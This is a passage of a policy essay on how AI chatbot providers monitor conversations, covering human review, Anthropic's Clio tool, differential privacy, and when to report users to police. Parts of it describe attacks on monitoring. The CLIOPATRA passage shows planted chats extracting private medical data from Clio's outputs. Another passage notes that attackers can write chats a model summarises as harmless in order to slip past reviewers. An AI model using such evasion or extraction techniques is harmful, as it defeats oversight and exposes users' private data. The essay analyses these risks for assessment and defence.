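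In practice, safety monitoring and model improvement overlap. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates a reply thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation for training. Anthropic may use flagged chats to improve its safety models even if the user has opted out of model improvement, and this can include chats flagged by mistake. Christakis recommends separate user controls for safety and improvement. A provider should also separate the staff who read for each purpose and their access, or permission to read for one purpose will become permission to read for both.

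Users also need to know about each purpose. Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI answered only after the story appeared, by pointing to a help page. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, and doesn't depend on whether a later recipient can identify them. OpenAI would therefore still have to inform European users even if it removed their names before contractors read the text.

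### What users know and whether it changes what they write

Most users probably don't know about human review. Someone who works with the Project Lily prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. Christakis cites a study by Julia Ive and colleagues in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots, though those risks include much more than human review. King and colleagues point out that people rarely read privacy policies and would need hundreds of hours to do so. Mentioning human review in a policy is therefore poor evidence that a user expected a person to read their conversations.

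It is less clear what users would do if they knew that a person may read flagged conversations. Christakis argues that uncertainty makes some people censor themselves and others reveal too much. Both are plausible, but his study doesn't measure what people write. No published experiment seems to compare what chatbot users write after being told about human review with what other users write.

The closest evidence concerns government surveillance. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in June 2013. The effect on chatbot use might be smaller, because a company cannot arrest anyone, or larger, because chats are more personal than reading an encyclopedia.

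A provider could test whether knowing about human review discourages people from asking about sensitive subjects by showing a prominent notice about it to a random half of new users. It could then compare how often the two groups ask about illness, debt or the law, using totals instead of reading their chats. If the group that saw the notice asked fewer of these questions, that loss would count against human review when the provider weighs its benefits and harms, but it wouldn't justify hiding the practice.

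### What to try before opening a chat

Before anyone reads a flagged conversation, the provider can run a second automated check that looks at more of the conversation than the first did, and send a person only the cases this check cannot resolve. As in two-stage screening, the second check will make some of the same mistakes as the first.

If a flag has not been dismissed, the reader can start with a redacted excerpt, such as the flagged exchange and a few messages around it, without names. This is enough to dismiss a flag on a game character or a résumé. Redaction works less well for threats, because the reader needs to know who is in danger, but the software can replace a name with a description such as "the user's former partner".

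A machine summary reveals even less, but it can mislead the reader. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that when Claude has to characterise a conversation, it tends to name a problem, even a minor one. It may describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", for example. If the question assumes that something is wrong, Claude will find a problem. The instructions should therefore let the model answer that it found nothing notable.

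Model-written summaries are safer for clearing users than for punishing them. If a summary describes a novelist researching a plot, the reviewer can dismiss the flag without opening the chat. If it describes an attack, the reviewer should check the text before banning anyone. Attackers could write chats that the model would summarize as harmless, so when a flag concerns the most serious harms, a person should read the flagged exchange regardless of the summary.

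### How Clio replaces reading with totals

Some questions about misuse don't concern any particular user. A provider may want to know whether a new feature attracts misuse, or which harmless topics its classifiers flag. Anthropic built Clio to answer such questions without anyone reading the chats, and by August 2026 had renamed it Anthropic Insights, according to Anthropic (2026). It works like this:

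1. A Claude model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a set question, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar answers.
3. The software discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
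5. A further check removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Staff browse the groups and their sizes, from broad categories down to narrow ones.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew. It recovered the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no group in the final output contained private information. This result is encouraging, but 5,000 conversations produce far fewer groups, so the audit could easily have missed a rare leak.

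Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations with this method costs $48.81. At that rate, a provider with 10 million conversations a day could analyse all of them for about $4,900 a day. Reading 100,000 conversations at one minute each would take a person nearly 1,700 hours.

Clio can also reduce human review by showing where classifiers go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups in which those scores and the classifiers' flags disagreed. This revealed the problem with résumés and game characters. A provider that fixes such an error no longer has to send those false positives to a reader. The comparison also revealed misuse the classifiers had missed, including translations of sexually explicit text.

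However, the privacy results don't apply to Clio's safety work. Anthropic promises on a help page that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a specific individual's behaviour, but this describes its use for research. Tamkin and colleagues explain that when Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it leaves out the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results, and some of them may then read flagged conversations. An assessor should therefore ask which version of Clio a provider means when it cites the tool as a substitute for reading conversations.

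#### How well the totals protect people

In 2026, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR study Claude conversations through the tool. The researchers received only totals and group descriptions, which Anthropic later published. Before publication, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They linked one group to a popular open-source project but did not identify any users.

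Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a stronger attacker in *CLIOPATRA*, with less reassuring results. They ran a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real public ones. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could add chats to the data before Clio analysed it. It extracted the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and its confident answers were almost always right. Clio's automated privacy check also missed major leaks.

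Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. The attacker would have to plant chats without knowing the research question or the sample dates, and those chats would have to be randomly sampled from an enormous amount of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, could learn the study's design in advance. The Imperial College audit doesn't resolve this disagreement, because Anthropic's threat model covers only outsiders who work from published results. For ordinary users, the risk still looks much smaller than the risk from a person reading their chats, though it would grow if more outsiders could design studies.

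#### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on AI models following instructions. Differential privacy instead puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the results. Suppose software analyses a set of conversations, and then analyses the same set with one conversation removed. Every possible result must be nearly as likely the second time as the first. For a method M, two sets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any collection of results E:

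Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε sets how far the probabilities may differ, and δ is a small extra allowance. When δ is zero, the probabilities may differ by about 10% if ε is 0.1, and one may be up to about 148 times the other if ε is 5. Software usually meets the limit by adding random noise. A smaller ε requires more noise, which gives more privacy but makes the results less accurate.

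At Google, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built Urania, a differentially private counterpart to Clio. Urania adds noise when it forms groups, estimates their sizes and counts keywords. A model then writes each description from the keywords alone, so it cannot copy a detail from someone's chat. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified Clio on a public set of chats. The ε totals below are the sums of the amounts they allowed for each step.

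| Privacy setting | Total ε | Largest permitted ratio between probabilities, ignoring δ | Share of topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 148 | 8% |

The setting that kept most topics has a leakage limit so loose that it guarantees almost nothing, though the real leakage may be far below it. The strictest setting kept only one topic in twelve, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to about 300. This is a serious problem for finding misuse, because misuse usually forms small groups, which noise hides most easily.

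The guarantee also covers each conversation separately, so someone who has discussed the same illness in 50 chats gets much weaker protection. Liu and colleagues leave protecting a person across all their conversations to future work.

Differential privacy therefore suits published research better than misuse monitoring. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), Google researchers describe using Urania to study what people ask for when they generate and edit images. Newer methods may lose less detail. *SHIP* (2026) proposes one and compares several algorithms with strict guarantees, including Urania.

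#### Why totals cannot settle an individual case

Suppose 200 accounts are used to ask how to scan company networks, and 180 of them belong to a criminal operation. The other 20 belong to students and security testers, but the totals don't show which ones. A provider that banned the whole group would punish those 20 for resembling the others.

Some conversations also end up under the wrong description. In Anthropic's checks, about 3% did not clearly fit the description of the group Clio had put them in. The company estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, but Clio assigns each to only one. Nobody reads the conversations in a research study, so these errors are hard to catch.

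Totals can also miss the most dangerous user, because one person planning a single attack doesn't form a group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

For these reasons, when Anthropic described Clio in 2024, it investigated accounts before banning them rather than banning them automatically on the basis of the tool's groups. But investigators don't have to start with an account's chats. Shared payment details or identical timing might separate the 180 criminal accounts from the other 20 before anyone reads a conversation.

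### Writing a review rule

A provider that has tried the less intrusive steps still needs a rule for the flags that remain. The table gives a cautious starting point for each choice and a reason to depart from it.

| Choice | Starting point | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A high score that a second check confirms | One missed case could kill many people |
| Amount opened | The flagged exchange and a few messages around it | The reader records why these are not enough |
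| User's identity | Hidden from the reader | The case depends on the account's history |
| Number of readers | One to dismiss a flag, two to ban | A delay would put someone in danger |
| Notice | Soon after the case closes | Notice would warn someone still under investigation |
| Appeal | To a reader who has not seen the case | None |

The **trigger score**, the score at which a person reads a flagged conversation, determines how many innocent people's chats are read. Suppose reviewers now read 1,086 flagged conversations a day, of which 86 are real misuse. Raising the score might reduce that to 260, of which 70 are real misuse. Reviewers would then read 810 fewer harmless chats but miss 16 real cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm, so each type of harm needs its own trigger score. When a conversation is flagged below the score, the provider can still block the answer without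 anyone reading the conversation.

**A second reader** shows the user's conversation to another stranger but can prevent many wrongful bans. If each reader upholds 95% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, one reader working alone on the same 1,086 conversations would ban about 82 misusers and 50 innocent people. If a second reader checks only those 132 cases, about 78 misusers and two or three innocent people would lose their accounts. The second check would therefore prevent nearly 50 wrongful bans but miss about four more misusers.

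Adding a second reader will help less than it would if the two readers' errors were independent, because readers tend to find the same cases confusing. The provider can make their errors more independent by not showing the second reader the first one's decision. Reporting a chat to the police raises further questions, so permission to read it should not count as permission to pass it on.

**Notice afterwards** is rare, and Christakis found that users usually cannot discover whether anyone selected their chat for review. He recommends telling them where feasible, or giving them a record of the kinds of access. Notice could warn attackers and help them learn what triggers a flag, which is a good reason to delay it during an investigation and to leave out the details of the classifier. It is a weaker reason to say nothing to someone whose flag the reader has dismissed. A short message a month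 later could give the date and purpose of the review and confirm that the provider took no action.

Some people would find such a message upsetting, particularly if they had written about abuse or suicide. The provider could let users choose between individual messages and a log in their settings. Either option would also give the provider a reason to flag fewer people, because the person affected would see each mistaken review.

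**Appeals** let a user supply facts that the chat doesn't contain, such as a contract for a security test. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025. In the second half of the year, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. This low rate doesn't show that the other bans were correct, because many banned accounts may belong to spammers who open another instead of appealing, and some innocent people give up. To estimate the error rate, the provider could have new readers check a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed. This would require some extra reading, but only of chats that had already led to a ban.

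## When to report a user to the police

A provider can't take back a police report the way it can reverse a mistaken ban. Once officers have a user's name, they decide whether to visit the user's home, make an arrest or seek a criminal charge. Reporting therefore has more serious consequences for the user than anything else a provider does with a conversation, but it may be the only step that protects someone the user intends to kill.

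### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some feared real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers declined, and OpenAI banned the account.

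On 10 February 2026, the same person, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and wounded at least 25 before dying at the scene, apparently by suicide. OpenAI contacted the RCMP, Canada's national police, after learning of the attack. Once the perpetrator's name became public, the company found a second ChatGPT account that its system for recognising banned users had missed, and reported it to the police too.

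On 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that in June OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning", but that it had since made its criteria more flexible and would report the same account if it discovered it today. OpenAI had begun revising the criteria several months before the letter, so the change was not purely a reaction to the shooting.

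| | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threshold | "Credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" | "Imminent and credible risk" |
| What the chat has to show | "Credible and imminent planning" | Possibly no target, means or timing, if there may still be a risk of imminent violence |
| Who helps with hard cases | OpenAI's staff and managers | Mental health and behavioural experts as well |
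| Outcome for this account | Ban only | Report to the police |

OpenAI has hardly changed its stated threshold, but mainly the evidence it needs to consider it met. The word "imminent" fits the new practice poorly, because the attack was eight months away when reviewers read the chats. If OpenAI would now report that account, it must be interpreting "imminent" loosely or giving it less weight than the seriousness of the threat. An assessor should therefore ask a provider for example cases on either side of its threshold, since nobody could have predicted from the wording alone what OpenAI did in June or what it would do now.

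Nobody knows whether a report in June would have prevented the shooting. Police might have visited, found no crime and left. Or they might have connected the chats with other warning signs. For example, the perpetrator had allegedly used the gaming platform Roblox to simulate a mass shooting in a shopping mall.

### Police reports about Claude users

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, as described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, and a human review team read them because of their severity and reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained the woman at home without incident. The sheriff said she later told investigators that she uses AI like a "diary".

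Tom's Hardware checked the court records and found that the Florida woman Anthropic reported to law enforcement was charged with making a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism, a felony (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement*, 2026). The charge carries up to 15 years in prison, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years After Anthropic Reported Her* (2026). The court set her arraignment for 2 November.

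By early October, Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's public documents describe a similar process of automated detection and human review, but that the company has not confirmed how it handled this conversation. The account of the flag, the review and the report therefore comes from investigators.

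The Florida messages named a target and mentioned a weapon, so they would have come close to meeting even a strict threshold, though the woman may not have meant them. The Florida law applies to threats sent in a way that another person may view, and a court may have to decide whether a chat with an AI model qualifies. If it does, a provider's practice of human review could be part of what makes a private outburst a crime.

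Other reports by Anthropic concern threats against the company itself. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises police records obtained by another local outlet, the San Francisco Standard. Anthropic went to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026 about threats to its staff or offices, and five of those threats came from conversations with Claude or its customer support service. In all five cases, it gave the police information that identified the user. The records describe three of them in some detail:

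- In June, a man in Oklahoma who was angry about a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee found a history of violent crime and considered the threat credible, though Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man later said that Anthropic had been right to report him. He still uses Claude.
- In July, a user threatened to bomb the headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic told the police the next day, and its analyst said he did not consider the threat credible, since no attack had occurred.
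- In August, a user wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". He later said he had been joking. The employee who spoke to the police was not worried for his own safety but wanted a record of the incident.

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the August message came on a Friday afternoon and that Anthropic called the police the following Tuesday. A company spokesperson described this as "our safeguards process working as intended". If so, the process includes reports that are not urgent and that the staff themselves do not always consider credible.

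Any employer might call the police about threats like these, and Brinsa cites a later incident in which guards in Anthropic's lobby stopped a man who said that an executive would be killed. But here the company that reads the conversation and decides whether to report it is also the possible victim. It should apply the same threshold to a threat against a stranger as to one against its chief executive. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because Anthropic has not published a threshold.

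In these cases, the provider must also decide how much to hand over. In the August case, Anthropic identified the user but refused to show the police his messages, citing internal policy. Daniel Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, criticises the company for reporting a user's speech and then withholding the evidence. Anthropic could reply that officers can get a warrant for the messages, which keeps a judge involved. But officers with only a name can still visit the user, and without the messages they are less able to recognise a joke beforehand. Giving them the threatening passage and the messages around it, without the rest of the user's history, would often be less intrusive overall.

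### What the law allows and requires

American law generally lets a provider report a threat but doesn't require it to. The Stored Communications Act restricts what covered companies may disclose to the government. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* explains that the Act has an emergency exception, which lets a provider disclose messages if it honestly believes that someone's life or physical safety is in serious danger and that the authorities need the information at once. PIPEDA, Canada's privacy law for companies, also permits emergency disclosure without requiring it. OpenAI therefore broke no law by not contacting the police in June 2025.

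The emergency exception fits the Florida case much better than the July bomb threat, which Anthropic reported after the threatened time had passed. For a report like that, a provider might rely on the user's consent to its privacy policy or on the exception for protecting its own rights and property. Anthropic's privacy policy is broader than the emergency exception because it allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property as well as to people. An assessor should check which standard staff apply.

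Child sexual abuse material is different because US law requires providers to report it. Once a provider knows of such material, it must report to NCMEC, the national clearinghouse, as soon as reasonably possible, and NCMEC forwards reports to the police. Fines for a first failure to report can reach $850,000 for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one.

Van Dort proposes a duty to report serious threats, similar to the duty to report child abuse images. Providers would send flagged content to a tipline, and independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. Experts would probably make better decisions than a company worried about lawsuits. But they would usually have to predict from a violent message what someone will do, whereas an abuse image is itself evidence of a crime. Because real threats are rare, most flags are wrong, and a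 duty to pass on everything that software flags would send the experts many harmless people's conversations. Requiring human review first would reduce that number, but the provider's staff would then read more chats.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to promptly inform the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a serious threat to someone's life or safety. Legislators wrote it for services that host users' content, so it may not cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

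The most relevant new legislation is Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* calls it the first Canadian bill to put direct safety duties on AI chatbots. A House of Commons committee was still examining the bill in early December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

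Canada's Bill C-34 would not set a threshold at which companies must call the police. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* describes weaker measures. When a user expresses an intention to hurt themselves or others, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a service staffed by people. A new regulator would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, and companies would have to give the regulator a safety plan that includes any criteria they have for reporting users to the police.

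Publishing such criteria would let outsiders compare providers, which they mostly can't do now. Critics worry about how companies would respond to penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, argues in the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that companies would monitor every chat and report doubtful cases to protect themselves. Real-time screening could trigger the interruptions without any storage. But Neilson's fear of excessive reporting is harder to dismiss, because a company risks a scandal and perhaps a fine if it fails to report a future killer, but will rarely suffer for reporting a harmless user.

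### Arguments over a lower threshold

Supporters of a lower threshold can point to several attackers who used chatbots before their attacks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. He says ChatGPT told the gunman when and where the most people would be, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible.

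The best argument for reporting earlier is that a provider sees only part of a person's life. Reviewers reading a violent chat don't know whether the user has just bought a gun or threatened a classmate. Reporting the user leaves the decision to the police, who may know or be able to find out. A provider that waits until a chat contains a target, a weapon and a date won't report people who discuss their anger with a chatbot but make their plans elsewhere.

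That argument works only if the police can check a report without doing much harm, and a visit from armed officers can be harmful. Van Dort warns that a police presence can startle people and that the situation can escalate until someone gets hurt. The danger is probably greatest for people in a mental health crisis, who are also likely to write alarming things to a chatbot. Someone who never posed a threat may still have to explain the visit to family and neighbours.

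A lower threshold for reporting users to the police could stop people from seeking help. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that without privacy protections people would hold back from using AI to learn, express themselves or look for support. A man with intrusive thoughts about hurting his family may never act on them, and a chatbot might persuade him to see a doctor. If he expects to be reported to the police, he may tell no one. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but it could lead to deaths as well as a loss of privacy.

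Regular reporting can also become an informal kind of state surveillance. EFF holds that the police need a warrant to obtain chat logs, and it wants companies to fight bulk demands, notify users and publish counts of the demands they receive. These protections don't cover a provider that volunteers the information, because the police don't have to demand it. Under the private search doctrine, the Fourth Amendment usually doesn't restrict the company's own search either. A provider under political pressure might gradually extend its reports from planned killings to planned protests. A fixed list of reportable harms would make such a change easier to notice.

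Together, these arguments support dropping a strict requirement for a target, means and timing when other evidence of intent is strong. They don't support reporting every disturbing chat, and they give the provider a reason to try something less drastic first whenever there is time.

### Steps short of the police

| Step | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources in the chat | Offers help at once, without anyone reading the conversation | The user can ignore them |
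| A restricted account | Withholds help with planning but lets the provider notice if the danger grows | Prolongs close monitoring |
| A ban | Ends this provider's help | The user can open another account or go elsewhere |
| Contact with a parent or a chosen contact | Involves someone who knows the user | That person may be abusive, or the intended victim |
| Referral to a crisis team | Brings trained people without starting a criminal case | Many places have none that can respond quickly |

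Crisis resources are the least intrusive of these steps, since software can show them to many people who don't need them with little harm. In its letter, OpenAI promises helplines specific to the user's country or region. Crisis resources do little to stop someone determined to hurt others. Claude gave a suicide helpline to the user who threatened to bomb Anthropic's headquarters, although that person had already written that they were not in crisis.

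When a user threatens violence, a ban can be a poor middle step between doing nothing and calling the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the future attacker's account but told nobody who might have intervened. It could then no longer see what that person wrote, except on a second account, which it failed to notice. Reviewers who are worried enough to discuss calling the police should decide what a ban would add and who, if anyone, will watch for danger afterwards. Restricting the account and monitoring it for a fixed period might be better, though the provider would have to justify the extra monitoring.

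Providers could consider contacting a parent when the user is a minor. OpenAI's parental controls, launched in September 2025, can alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if the system detects signs of serious distress. The Tumbler Ridge perpetrator was 18 at the time of the attack and may have been a minor when OpenAI reviewed the chats. A parent can lock away a gun or arrange an appointment without creating a police record. But the provider may not know whether the home is safe, and a teenager who wrote about violence by a parent could be in more danger after the call. Adult users could choose an emergency contact in advance, which would at least give them some say in who finds out.

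When someone appears ready to kill within hours, less intrusive steps are not enough, and the provider should call the police first. When it reports a user in a less urgent case, it should record which less intrusive steps it considered and why they would not have protected the people at risk.

### Counting the chats that led to nothing

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that a reporting threshold can fail, but it doesn't show how many harmless people would be exposed to the police by a threshold low enough to have caught the account involved. To find out, OpenAI would need to count the users whose chats looked about as alarming in June 2025 and who never hurt anyone.

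Suppose a provider's reviewers confirm in one year that 10,000 users have described serious violence in disturbing detail, and five of those users later attack someone.

| Whom the provider reports | Users reported | Later attackers among them | Others reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who mention a target, means and timing | 200 | 2 | 198 |
| Also users whom experts consider a serious risk | 2,000 | 4 | 1,996 |
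| All 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 9,995 |

Under the second rule, the provider would report two more attackers than under the first, along with 1,798 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or about 900 for each additional attacker. If the police can stop only half of the attackers reported to them, about 1,800 such people would be reported for each attack prevented. Many would accept that to prevent a school shooting, provided the police visits were calm and nearly always harmless. If one visit in 100 ended in an injury or a wrongful arrest, 18 people would be harmed. Under the third rule, the provider would report one more attacker than under the second but make 7,999 more mistaken reports, which is much harder to defend.

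These figures are invented, and the real ones could be far better or far worse. In its letter, OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts it reviewed for violence or how many more it would report under the new criteria. Anthropic's government requests report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from law enforcement, but it leaves out the reports Anthropic makes on its own initiative.

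Anyone who reads the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator's chats now knows what happened, so the warning signs seem obvious. That makes it easier to overlook that we don't know how many similar users hurt no one. OpenAI could test the effect of hindsight by mixing those chats with chats from similar users who are not known to have hurt anyone, and asking reviewers who don't know the outcomes which users they would report. If the reviewers picked out the perpetrator's account and few others, the June decision not to report it would look like an avoidable mistake. If they also picked out hundreds of the others, it would look more like a hard decision with a terrible outcome.

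Providers can't set the threshold from a single mistaken report either. The case of the man who said he was joking about Amodei isn't evidence enough that Anthropic reports too many people, just as Tumbler Ridge isn't evidence enough that OpenAI reports too few.

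## What evidence each level of intrusion needs

A provider can easily count the conversations it stores, opens and passes to the police, but to justify these intrusions it also needs to know what less intrusive monitoring would have achieved. European and Canadian law require that comparison but don't specify how much evidence it needs. Janjeva and colleagues offer assessors questions under six headings, from the sensitivity of the data to the urgency of the threat. They deliberately set no threshold, though, and someone who has to approve or reject a monitoring system needs a more definite standard.

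### A graded standard

The table below is a proposal, not a summary of existing law, and its time limits are matters of judgement. It requires stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm to innocent users and be harder to undo.

| Level | What the provider must show | How sure it must be | Who checks | When the permission lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-exchange scanning | The harm is real, the classifier catches a useful share of it, and the provider knows which honest users it blocks | Reasonable grounds, from tests before launch and error rates afterwards | Staff who did not build the classifier, and the public through published error rates | After a year, or when the classifier gets a new target |
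| Storage | It catches serious cases in time that scanning misses, and neither a shorter period nor customer-held logs would do | More likely than not, with the margin of error stated | An outside auditor | After six months |
| Human review | Readers correct errors that a second automated check leaves, and enough of the chats they open are real misuse | Clear evidence for each type of harm | An outside auditor, using access logs and test cases | After six months for the policy; when the case closes for a particular chat |
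| Police reports | They protect people whom lesser steps would not, and the provider has estimated how many harmless users it reports | Clear evidence for the policy; a specific and serious danger for one user | An independent panel, after every report | After a year for the policy; each report needs a new decision |

A provider needs less certainty to store a chat than to have a person review it, because it can delete a stored chat but can't make a reviewer forget one. Scanning requires the least certainty, since a mistake usually results in a refused answer.

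Emergencies complicate this order. Janjeva and colleagues cite research in which intelligence analysts tolerated more false positives when time was short, because missing a real threat could be much worse. A provider that believes someone will be killed tonight can't wait for a panel to review its report, so the panel does so afterwards. A provider can cite urgency to justify a quick decision about one person, but not to justify weak evidence for a storage rule that has been in force for months.

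With the lapse dates, monitoring stops unless the provider justifies it again, rather than continuing until critics prove that it should stop. A police lawyer told Janjeva and colleagues that the lawyer's organisation had ended projects it no longer expected to work, which requires someone to keep checking whether each project is still likely to work. At each renewal, the provider should also list every system that uses the same conversations, because several modest intrusions can add up to a serious one.

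An outside panel needs some power to be useful. De Mello Barreto suggests that government-mandated monitoring have independent boards to watch for its gradual expansion, and that users be able to sue if someone improperly accesses or shares their data. Both ideas would also suit voluntary monitoring, though a provider is unlikely to give its users a right to sue unless the law requires it.

### Evidence for a policy and evidence about a person

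Statistics can justify a policy, but they can't show what a particular user intends. If a trial showed that human review prevents 50 wrongful bans a day, the provider would have a good reason to employ reviewers, but it would still need separate evidence about a user before opening that user's chat.

| Step | Evidence the provider needs about the user |
|---|---|
| Scanning an exchange | None, because the provider scans everyone |
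| Keeping a conversation past its ordinary deletion date | A flag that a second check has confirmed |
| Opening it | A question that only a reader can settle, such as whether a threat belongs to a novel |
| Reporting the user to the police | A reader's written finding that someone is in serious danger and that lesser steps would not protect them |

People often confuse the two kinds of evidence when they interpret a classifier's results. A recall of 95% may help justify a policy, but it doesn't mean a flagged user is 95% likely to be a misuser.

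The opposite mistake is to justify a policy, such as a lower threshold for police reports, with one memorable case.

### What each level adds

The most useful figure for comparing two levels of monitoring is the incremental yield, the number of serious cases that the more intrusive level catches in time and the less intrusive one misses. Providers have an incentive to report a more flattering number. If analysis of stored chats detects 85 attacks, 55 of which real-time screening had already caught, a provider may credit storage with all 85 even though it added only 30.

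A case should count only if the provider detects it early enough to prevent harm. The provider should record late detections separately, because they have some value but less than prevention.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) contains one of the few public figures that resemble an incremental yield. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 child abuse reports to NCMEC. It made 12,614 of them after hash-matching, which only recognises known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued abuse images, which requires interpreting the picture. If Anthropic counted each report once, the classifier added about 16 reports for every 100 from hash-matching.

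This is a substantial gain, and new images may lead police to children who are still in danger. But Anthropic doesn't publish how many of the classifier's 2,018 reports turned out to be correct, or how many harmless pictures its staff looked at to produce them. The published categories, including 193 reports about grooming and similar offences, add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports unexplained.

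Each added step of monitoring usually yields less than the one before. Janjeva and colleagues describe a point beyond which more surveillance reduces harm too little to justify the extra intrusion, though they consider it hard to locate. A provider can look for this point by reporting the yield of each step separately, instead of comparing its whole system to no monitoring.

### A worked test

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, and hackers use its model in 100 serious campaigns a year. All the figures in this test are invented. Each total includes the campaigns that per-exchange screening finds.

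| System | Campaigns found | Fewer than the 30-day provider store | Why it is less intrusive than the 30-day provider store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-exchange screening | 55 | 30 | The provider stores nothing |
| 7-day provider store | 75 | 10 | The provider holds each conversation for 23 fewer days |
| 30-day customer-held logs | 82 | 3 | The provider's staff cannot read the logs |
| 30-day provider store | 85 | – | – |

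The first seven days of storage reveal 20 more campaigns than screening, nearly three per day of storage. The next 23 days reveal ten more, fewer than one for every two days. To find those ten, the provider has to store 230 million more conversations at any time.

Courts and scholars disagree about how effective an alternative must be to make the 30-day provider store unnecessary. If an alternative must be equally effective, it has to find at least 85 campaigns. None does, so the store passes the necessity test. At the balancing stage, the provider would still have to justify holding 300 million conversations itself to find three more campaigns than customer-held logs would.

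Suppose the assessor decided in advance that losing up to five campaigns in 100 is acceptable for this kind of harm. Customer-held logs lose three, so they are an adequate substitute for the 30-day provider store, which therefore fails the test. The 7-day store loses ten, so it would not be an adequate substitute.

The second answer applies only to customers who can hold their own logs. Consumers currently can't, so the best alternative for them is the 7-day store. That store misses ten campaigns, so the 30-day provider store passes the test for consumers on either approach. This would change if the provider could reasonably build consumers an equivalent of customer-held logs. Because the result can differ between groups of users, the assessor should run the test separately for each group.

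#### If each figure could be wrong by five

Detection rates are estimates. Suppose the true number for each system could be up to five higher or lower.

| Alternative | Campaigns lost, best estimate | Campaigns lost, full range | Does the 30-day provider store survive if alternatives must be equally effective? | Does it survive if losing five is acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-exchange screening | 30 | 20 to 40 | Yes | Yes |
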